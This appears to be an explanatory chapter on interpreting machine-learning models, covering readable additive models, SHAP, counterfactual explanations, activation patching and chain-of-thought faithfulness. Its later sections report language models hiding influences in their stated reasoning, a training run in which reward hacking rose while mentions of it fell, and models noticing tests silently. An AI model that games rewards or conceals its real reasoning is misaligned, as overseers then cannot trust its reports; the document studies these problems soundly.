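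The training program builds each curve from many small decision trees. Each tree uses a single input and corrects some of the error that remains after the earlier trees. The program repeats this on 100 random resamples of the records and averages the results. The variation among those results shows how uncertain each part of a curve is. The program then ranks all pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and adds the best few to the model. The pneumonia model has 46 single-input terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

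On the test patients, this model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (averages of many large decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Without the pairwise terms it reached 0.854. The gaps are small, but on these records the readable model was no less accurate than the others. The result also held on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, where the additive model came within 0.001 of the best opaque model.

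A reader can work out how each curve affects a prediction. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Leaving the pairwise terms aside, the predicted odds of death for an 86-year-old are therefore e^0.62, or about 1.9, times those for an otherwise identical 45-year-old. The curves can also expose quirks in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, and the researchers traced it to a lack of recorded rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently treated all rates in that range as normal, and the database stored them as zero, the value recorded for 91 percent of patients.

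### Editing the asthma term

Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its curve has only two points. The model learned that "yes" lowers the risk. An expert can set this term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions overall.

In the records from the earlier invented example, 8.85 percent of asthmatic patients died, compared with 11 percent of other patients, so the fitted asthma term lowers the log odds by about 0.24. If an expert sets the term to zero, the model will predict a risk of roughly 11 percent for asthmatic patients, and a hospital that sends home everyone below 10 percent would then admit them. But that prediction is still less than half of their 25 percent risk at home. To make the model predict 25 percent, the expert would have to raise the term to about +0.99. The expert would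 need to get that figure from outside the model, because the model was fitted to patients who mostly received intensive care.

Setting the asthma term to zero after training works better than deleting asthma from the data beforehand, because without asthma the model could learn the same misleading pattern from wheezing. If asthma stays in the data, its term captures most of that pattern, and setting the term to zero removes what it captured. Any pairwise term that includes asthma also needs to be set to zero.

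### Searching risk curves for traces of treatment

Doctors noticed the asthma pattern because they know asthma is dangerous. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) automated part of the search for similar patterns. They reasoned that a patient's untreated risk probably changes smoothly with a blood test result, but doctors often start treatment at a round number. If the risk curve jumps or reverses near such a number, treatment may be the cause.

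To test for a jump, they compare the fitted curve f with a version f̃ that has a straight line in place of the jump, and calculate how much better the original accounts for the recorded deaths:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

To test for a reversal, they calculate the slope at each step of the curve and look for sign changes. They count only peaks, where risk rises and then falls, because a dip usually marks the healthy range.

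In the pneumonia records, their additive model gave patients with asthma 20 percent lower odds of dying, so a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11 percent had a risk of about 9 percent. The odds were 18 percent lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30 percent lower with a history of chest pain. Neither test could have flagged these inputs, since a yes-or-no input has no curve that could jump or bend, so a reader still has to know that asthma is dangerous to notice the problem.

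The tests are more useful for measurements. Lengerich and colleagues applied them to three datasets collected over three decades in the intensive care units of one hospital. Blood sodium is normally between 135 and 145 mEq/L, and the risk of death rose above that range, as expected. But in all three datasets the risk began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest dataset, which covers 76,540 hospital stays, staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium.

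Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the newest dataset, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and lower above that range. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The drop in risk at high creatinine levels was stronger than in the previous dataset, perhaps because treatment had improved. A system that gave priority to patients with the highest predicted risk could therefore take treatment away from patients who were alive because of it.

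The match between treatment and falling risk is good evidence, but not proof, that treatment explains these reversals. Risk might also fall at very high creatinine because more of those patients are on long-term dialysis, and they can be more stable than patients whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues accept that prospective studies are needed to establish the cause, and that some jumps may appear only because few patients had values in that range.

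### The case for using only readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one would do. She points out that an explanation computed afterwards cannot be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader does not know which ones.

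An explanation can also match a model's outputs without matching how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, found that race mattered in the approximation even after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She does not prove that COMPAS ignores race, but argues that the approximation could not settle the question.

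Rudin also finds that, contrary to common belief, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tables of records with meaningful columns. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a three-rule model was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries on a form with 130 entries, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one error.

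Her theoretical argument starts from underspecification. If the set of equally good models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can read. She presents this as a conjecture, and the examples support it for tabular data. But the argument is no reason to think that the readable model is any closer to the true causes than the others in the set.

Cynthia Rudin suggests that governments ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate the readable alternatives are, which would at least force them to try those alternatives.

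### Where readable models fall short

Images and text are the hardest cases, because a single pixel or word means little and a separate curve for each would be useless. Rudin describes image networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but the network also learns its measure of similarity, so it may be unclear why two parts count as similar. Rudin's paper describes no equivalent for the large language models that came into wide use later.

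Correlated inputs cause trouble even in tables. Caruana and colleagues warn that if developers added or removed an input and retrained the model, the curves for other inputs would change. In the extreme case, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and these three models make identical predictions:

f = x₁
f = x₂
f = ½x₁ + ½x₂

A reader who saw only the first model would conclude that x₂ did not matter. That is true of the first model, but the data did not favor that model. For the same reason, Caruana and colleagues do not claim to know why the risk of dying from pneumonia jumps at ages 67 and 86. Retirement, a change of insurance, different treatment by doctors or an accident of the sample could explain the jumps.

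Reviewers who read a model also find only the errors they recognise. The logistic regression from the 1990s was readable, yet the project team did not notice that chronic lung disease and chest pain also seemed to protect patients. An effect in the expected direction but of the wrong size would be even harder to notice. Errors are also easier to miss in large models. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it by showing, for each of three patients, the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. This is a sensible way to explain those predictions, but a harmful term could easily be among the thousands that nobody looks at.

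### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Organisations that keep an opaque model often explain it with feature attribution, which divides the model's output into a score for each input. A popular method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction. For a model with n inputs, the score of input i is:

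φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of inputs that does not include i, and v(T) is the model's average output when only the inputs in T have the person's values. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in v when i is added.

To calculate v(T), someone has to decide what values to give the inputs outside T. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare two choices. The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole population. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the values in T:

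Marginal: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]
Conditional: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T]

They show the difference with the model f = x₁, where x₂ is again an exact copy of x₁, and both are 0 or both are 1 with equal probability. For a person with both equal to 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| Inputs with the person's values | v(T), marginal | v(T), conditional |
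|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The score for x₂ averages its contribution when it comes first and when it comes second:

Marginal: φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0
Conditional: φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The marginal version gives x₂ nothing and x₁ the full 0.5. The conditional version gives each of them half, although the model ignores x₂.

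The marginal score measures how the output would change if someone typed a different value into the program. Janzing and colleagues argue that this is the right thing to measure when explaining a model, because the inputs cause the output no matter what causes what outside the computer. The conditional score measures how much a fact about a person would help someone guess the output, which can also be useful. If a bank's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, a conditional score could show that its decisions still differ by ethnicity, though it would not show that the program uses ethnicity.

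The marginal version also has a weakness, because it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. The training data does not determine how a more complicated model behaves on these combinations, yet that behaviour affects the scores.

The marginal version is also called "interventional" SHAP, a name that is easy to misread because the intervention changes the program's input, not the patient. Typing "no asthma" into the pneumonia model would raise the predicted risk, and a marginal score would correctly show that the model treats asthma as protective. For an additive model without pairwise terms, the score is the height of the curve above its average, f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)], so SHAP adds nothing to what a reader can already see from the curve.

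*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for causal relations among the features. It calculates v(T) by intervening on a feature and letting the effects spread to the features it influences. In the example with the copy, x₂ gets half of the credit if it causes x₁, because changing x₂ then changes x₁ and with it the output, but it gets none if x₁ causes x₂. The data are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to supply the causal direction. Even then, the score explains the model's output, not what happens to the person.

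### What a score leaves open

It is natural to assume that if income has a positive score, a higher income would raise the output. But this can be wrong even for the marginal version. Suppose two models estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, using only income, and suppose half of the comparison group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
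| $20,000 | 0% | 60% |
| $40,000 (the applicant) | 50% | 50% |
| $60,000 | 60% | 0% |

The two models' estimates both average 30 percent over the comparison group, so income gets a score of +20 points for the applicant under both. But earning more would raise her estimate under model A and lower it under model B.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the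 actual one.

Suppose a reviewer uses such a score to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves when one input changes within some range of the person's value. For example, the output might rise with income or fall with it. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the reviewer's chance of being right when the second hypothesis is true, and specificity is the chance of being right when the first is true. Their sum cannot exceed 1, which is the sum the reviewer would get by tossing a coin.

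The theorem requires a comparison group that includes values outside the range in question, and a family of possible models rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not. The theorem also concerns the worst case, since both chances refer to whichever model in the family would mislead the reviewer most often, and real training might rarely produce such models.

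Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used feature scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They then checked the predictions by changing the input and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. The gradient is the model's slope at the person's exact values, while LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs for slightly altered versions of those values. On images, every method predicted about as well as guessing.

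Choosing a better attribution method may not solve the problem. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no method was best under all conditions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring groups instead.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* how much an explanation of a single prediction can reveal about a model's other predictions. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the prediction alone leaves possible. SHAP rules out no such pattern on any finite sample of people when the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, but it does rule some out when the depth is limited. Gradients are likewise informative only if the model's slope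 cannot change too quickly. A developer who could guarantee such a limit would make the explanation more useful by publishing the guarantee with it.

Saliency maps explain even less about a model's decision. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. They can still reveal features worth testing, as they did with the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays.

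### Using an explanation to contest a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have reversed the decision. In its strict form, it is the nearest set of inputs x′ with a different outcome:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had owed $1,000 less. This statement is about the bank's software, unlike the counterfactuals in Pearl's third layer, which are about what would have happened to the person. Programs that search for such explanations usually return a small change that would alter the decision, without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. Günther and colleagues prove that, without this guarantee, the explanations are uninformative for flexible models.

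People who receive an explanation may want to use it to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the common methods cannot show this, even when a person's intuitions about the case are correct. If an explanation reveals that the bank would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant, and the two should be treated alike, then one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, this suggests that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case, but that is true of most models. Intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a bank may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

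Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence. An applicant could show that the bank had wrong information about her and that the correct information would reverse the decision. She could present relevant facts that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay. Or she could show that equally good models disagree about her. If the bank's training process could have produced 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 would reject her and 30 would approve her, then at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is correct.

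*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives a more hopeful assessment of counterfactual explanations, provided organisations give people procedural support in using them. It also cites the objection that interpreting an explanation correctly requires statistical and subject knowledge that many people lack.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider a model's decision correct, given the facts it uses, if it follows from the true probability of the outcome among people with those facts. In the pneumonia records, asthmatic patients died less often, so a low risk score for such a patient would meet this statistical standard. To contest the score, the patient would need to know why the other asthmatic patients had survived.

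### Why advice needs a causal model

People can also treat a counterfactual explanation as advice on how to get a better decision next time, which researchers call recourse. But the explanation changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed, and a person often cannot do that. Suppose a bank approves applicants when

income (in thousands of dollars) + 2 × years in current job ≥ 60

An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for five years scores 50. The bank tells her that it would have approved her with an income of $50,000. She finds a new job at that salary, which resets her years in the job to zero, and she scores 50 again. The bank described the formula accurately, but to give useful advice it also needed to know that changing jobs affects both inputs.

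Advice can also change the decision without changing what the decision is meant to predict. Freiesleben and colleagues say that recourse should do both, so that the bank approves the loan and the applicant repays it. Suppose half of all applicants are careful with money. Of the careful ones, 90 percent have a savings account and 95 percent repay their loans. Of the others, 10 percent have an account and 65 percent repay. If having an account has no effect on repayment, then:

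P(repay | account) = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%
P(repay | no account) = 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68%

A bank that requires a predicted 85 percent chance of repayment will reject everyone without a savings account, and its counterfactual explanations will list opening one as a way to get approved. If they all do, the bank will approve them, but their repayment rate will still be only 68 percent. The rate among all account holders will fall from 92 to 80 percent. Once the bank retrains its model on the new records, a savings account will no longer be enough to get a loan, even for the careful applicants who already had one.

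## Examining a network's internal computations and its written reasoning

Feature scores relate a model's output to its inputs and skip the steps in between. A reviewer who has the network's file can study those steps directly by running the network, recording every value it computes, and overwriting one to see how the output changes. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to recover the simpler procedure that a trained network follows. Some language models also write out reasons before they decide, which a reviewer can read. Both kinds of evidence can help show which dependences a model has learned, but both can mislead.

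### Activation patching

An activation is the value that a unit produces on a particular run. In activation patching, a reviewer copies an activation from one run into another to find out whether it affects the output. An invented bank's network is small enough to show the whole procedure. It takes an applicant's monthly income, monthly outgoings and the monthly repayment on the loan, and computes:

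h₁ = income − outgoings
h₂ = repayment
approve if h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0

| Applicant | Income | Outgoings | Repayment (h₂) | h₁ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $3,000 | $1,800 | $500 | 1,200 | Approve |
| Ben | $2,000 | $1,700 | $200 | 300 | Approve |
| Cara | $2,500 | $1,900 | $700 | 600 | Reject |

To test whether h₁ matters to Anna's approval, a reviewer takes four steps:

1. Run the network on Ben's application and save the value of h₁, which is 300.
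2. Run the network on Anna's application as far as h₁.
3. Replace Anna's 1,200 with Ben's 300.
4. Let the network finish. It computes 300 − 500 = −200 and rejects Anna.

Only h₁ changed, so h₁ affects the decision. The reviewer has made an intervention in Pearl's sense, do(h₁ = 300), but on the network rather than on a person.

A swap that doesn't change the output is weaker evidence than one that does. If the reviewer uses Cara's 600 instead of Ben's 300, the network still approves Anna, even though it uses h₁ the same way as before. In a larger network, another unit may carry the same information, so patching either one alone has no effect. Researchers therefore repeat the test over many pairs of inputs.

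### Scoring a simpler causal model

Patching can show that h₁ matters without showing what it represents. Causal abstraction is the claim that a network implements a simpler causal model. For this to be true, each variable in the simpler model must correspond to some part of the network, and intervening on that part must have the same effect as intervening on the variable.

Suppose the reviewer has two candidates for what the bank's network does:

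Model 1: L = income − outgoings; approve if L ≥ repayment
Model 2: C = outgoings + repayment; approve if income ≥ C

Model 1 works out the money left over each month, and Model 2 works out total commitments. They make the same decision about every possible applicant, so nobody could tell them apart by feeding in applications and reading the decisions. But they disagree about what happens when someone changes the middle step. An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network and in the simpler model and compares the results. For a base applicant b and a source applicant s, the reviewer runs b's application through the network with h₁ taken from s, and runs it through the simpler model with L (or C) taken from s. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of N such swaps on which the two decisions agree:

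IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ network(b, h₁ ← h₁(s)) = model(b, L ← L(s)) ]

With three applicants there are six swaps:

| Base ← source | Network | Prediction if h₁ holds L | Prediction if h₁ holds C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna ← Ben | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Anna ← Cara | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Ben ← Anna | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Ben ← Cara | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Cara ← Anna | Approve | Approve | Approve |
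| Cara ← Ben | Reject | Reject | Approve |

Model 1 scores 100 percent and Model 2 scores 33 percent. The reviewer can conclude that h₁ holds the money left over.

### When the translation does the work

Single units in real networks rarely stand for single ideas, so researchers look for a variable in a combination of units. They apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to all the activations in a layer, swap some of the resulting numbers, convert everything back with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the simpler model's as often as possible. The researchers then measure IIA on swaps they did not use in training.

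A map can make the wrong model look right, even in the bank's network. Add a third unit, h₃, which copies the applicant's income and which the output ignores. Then let the map compute

z₁ = h₃ − h₁ + h₂

and keep h₂ and h₃ as they are. For Ben, z₁ is 2,000 − 300 + 200 = 1,900, his total commitments. To put Ben's commitments into Anna's run, the reviewer sets z₁ to 1,900, keeps Anna's other two numbers and converts back:

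h₁ = h₃ + h₂ − z₁ = 3,000 + 500 − 1,900 = 1,600

The network computes 1,600 − 500 = 1,100 and approves Anna, as Model 2 predicts. The same algebra works for every pair of applicants, so Model 2 now scores 100 percent as well. But no unit holds total commitments, and the output does not depend on h₃. The map produced the number 1,600 by doing Model 2's arithmetic outside the network, and that number is not the money left over for either Anna or Ben.

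### How many explanations pass the tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the field's tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several procedures compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ. The network was small enough for the researchers to list all the possibilities.

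The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign a logical operation to every unit that were consistent with its activations. They found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for places in the network where each would have an IIA of 100 percent. They found 159 such places, including at least one for each procedure.

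Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started from procedures. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect location for a procedure, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, probably because the network had fewer units to spare.

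In these totals, the same procedure found in two different places counts as two explanations. A reviewer who wants to know only which procedure the network follows can ignore some of those differences, but two different procedures also passed perfectly, and that finding still matters. Méloux and colleagues accept that these are toy networks and that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale should show why. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

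Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about alignment maps. If φ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input is lost.
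- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers on the task.

The bank's original network breaks the second condition. Once it has subtracted outgoings from income, it cannot distinguish an applicant with an income of $3,000 and outgoings of $1,800 from one with $2,000 and $800. Adding h₃ restored that information, which let the map recover total commitments. Large networks have plenty of room for such information. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the condition if rounding is ignored.

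Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one middle step, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only those with 160 million or more had learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, they could align the algorithm to models of every size, and they reached an IIA of 100 percent even on untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

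The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In another task, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small. The score on the main task also dropped to a low level when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training. This failure is useful to reviewers because a map that has captured how a network works should also work for new names.

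### Replies to the problem

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. Méloux and colleagues describe how critics of distributed alignment search warned that a swap can activate dormant pathways, which the network does not normally use, such as h₃ in the bank's network. Defenders answered that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the output. That is enough for many purposes. Models 1 and 2 agree about every applicant, so a bank that believes the wrong one will still forecast every decision correctly. The error matters only when someone acts on the details of the explanation. For example, an engineer who believed Model 2 might try to limit the influence of income by editing h₃, but the edit would have no effect.

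Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the most extreme results, but it is justified only if networks store information linearly, and researchers disagree about that. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence of non-linear storage in several kinds of network. Part of the dispute is about how to interpret the same findings. Sutter and colleagues count work by Engels and colleagues as evidence against linear storage, while the other paper describes that work as showing linear features that need several dimensions.

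Linear maps can also mislead, as the example with h₃ suggests. *Parasite Features* (November 2026) gives conditions under which a linear map can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. In one of its experiments, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. According to the paper, finding such an imitation does not rule out the real variable, since the model may store it in a form the map cannot capture. The paper recommends harder test tasks, and more flexible maps where simple ones fail.

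A high IIA is therefore hard to interpret alone. A reviewer should also ask how flexible the map was, what score the same method gives on an untrained copy of the network, and whether the score stays high on kinds of cases excluded from the map's training. The bank's false explanation would pass the last check, because its algebra is exact for every applicant. To catch it, a reviewer would have to edit h₃ directly and notice that the decisions stay the same.

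### Traits that nobody entered

Some tools built for language models can show what a model has inferred about a person, which is more relevant to lending or hiring than names in sentences or logical functions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, developed at the AI company Anthropic. It consists of two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the text has to carry information about the original. Among other things, the texts named a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer these from the conversation.

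Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess written loan applications that have no field for gender. If a tool that describes the model's activations in text refers to an applicant as a woman, the reviewer learns something the application form doesn't show. But a model can represent a fact without using it in the decision. To find out whether gender matters, the reviewer would have to use patching, which means replacing the part of the activation that seems to carry gender with the same part from a similar application by a man, and see whether the decision changes. Even then, the swapped part might also carry occupation, which often correlates with gender.

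The text itself may be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their case studies with other methods. In one study, the tool showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its writing. The tool also helped automated investigators find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

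Other tools read single concepts from a network's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that leaves out noisy parts of the data used to build it. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiment. Their version uses one linear map per layer, so it too depends on information being stored in a form that a linear map can read.

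### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce it like any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so the stated reasons may not have determined the answer. A caseworker who reads "income is stable and debts are low, so approve" can't assume that this records how the model decided. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately represents the reasoning behind the output. It notes that no known correct explanation exists for comparison, and that methods based on a model's internals are hard to apply to the largest models, which are often proprietary. Early tests, including one by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, therefore estimated faithfulness by changing the input and observing the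 output.

In a common experimental design, the researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write a long "thinking" text before a separate visible answer. It analysed 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the result. The model acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text in 55.4 percent of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, in both texts in 32.3 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. A reviewer who saw only the answers would have learned about the hint in about 33 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for a reviewer who could read both texts. The gap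 between thinking and answer varied widely between models and kinds of hint, and exceeded 90 percent for some combinations.

The 88 percent is encouraging, but it applies to hints that are easy to name. A reviewer of loan decisions may worry about more diffuse influences, such as the tone of a letter or the sound of a surname. The test also works only for cues the researcher thought to plant.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares stated with measured influences more systematically. It finds out which concepts in the input have the greatest effect on a model's answers, and checks whether the model's explanations mention the same ones. The paper tested the method on three language models and two sets of questions, and it reports not only how unfaithful the explanations were but also in what way. Applied to loans, the comparison might produce invented figures like these:

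| Concept in the application | Decisions that change when it changes | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30% | 95% |
| Existing debts | 5% | 90% |
| Neighbourhood | 25% | 2% |

The explanations leave out neighbourhood, which has a large effect on the decision, so a reader would miss a possible source of discrimination. They also overstate the effect of debts, so a rejected applicant who paid off her debts because of the explanation would probably be rejected again.

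Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which a model took a plainly illogical step and did not admit it. To test whether the models could recognise these errors, the researchers asked each model, in a separate session, to judge the steps in its own solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 solutions where a human had confirmed an error, while Qwen 72B did so in 3 of 10. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of making such errors. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also flagged 40 of the 56 solutions without a confirmed error. Because it flagged most solutions in both groups, its perfect score on the confirmed errors is weak evidence that it recognised them.

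### Penalising what a model writes

Developers may be tempted to penalise a model in training when its reasoning mentions something improper. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means scoring well by a shortcut that does not do the task as intended.

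Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. A reviewer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model did not mention also rose, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

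Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that penalising the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

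Similarly, if a bank's developers penalised a loan model whenever its reasoning mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood, the model might stop mentioning it but still use it in decisions. Anyone reviewing a model's written reasoning should therefore ask whether the developers ever rewarded or penalised the model for what its reasoning said.

### Where the field stands

Laboratories have become less confident that they can fully explain how a large network works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure progress on. Anthropic's team has now made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by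 breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng adds that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could control what appeared in its chain of thought better than any current model can, and that nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark for this did not yet exist.

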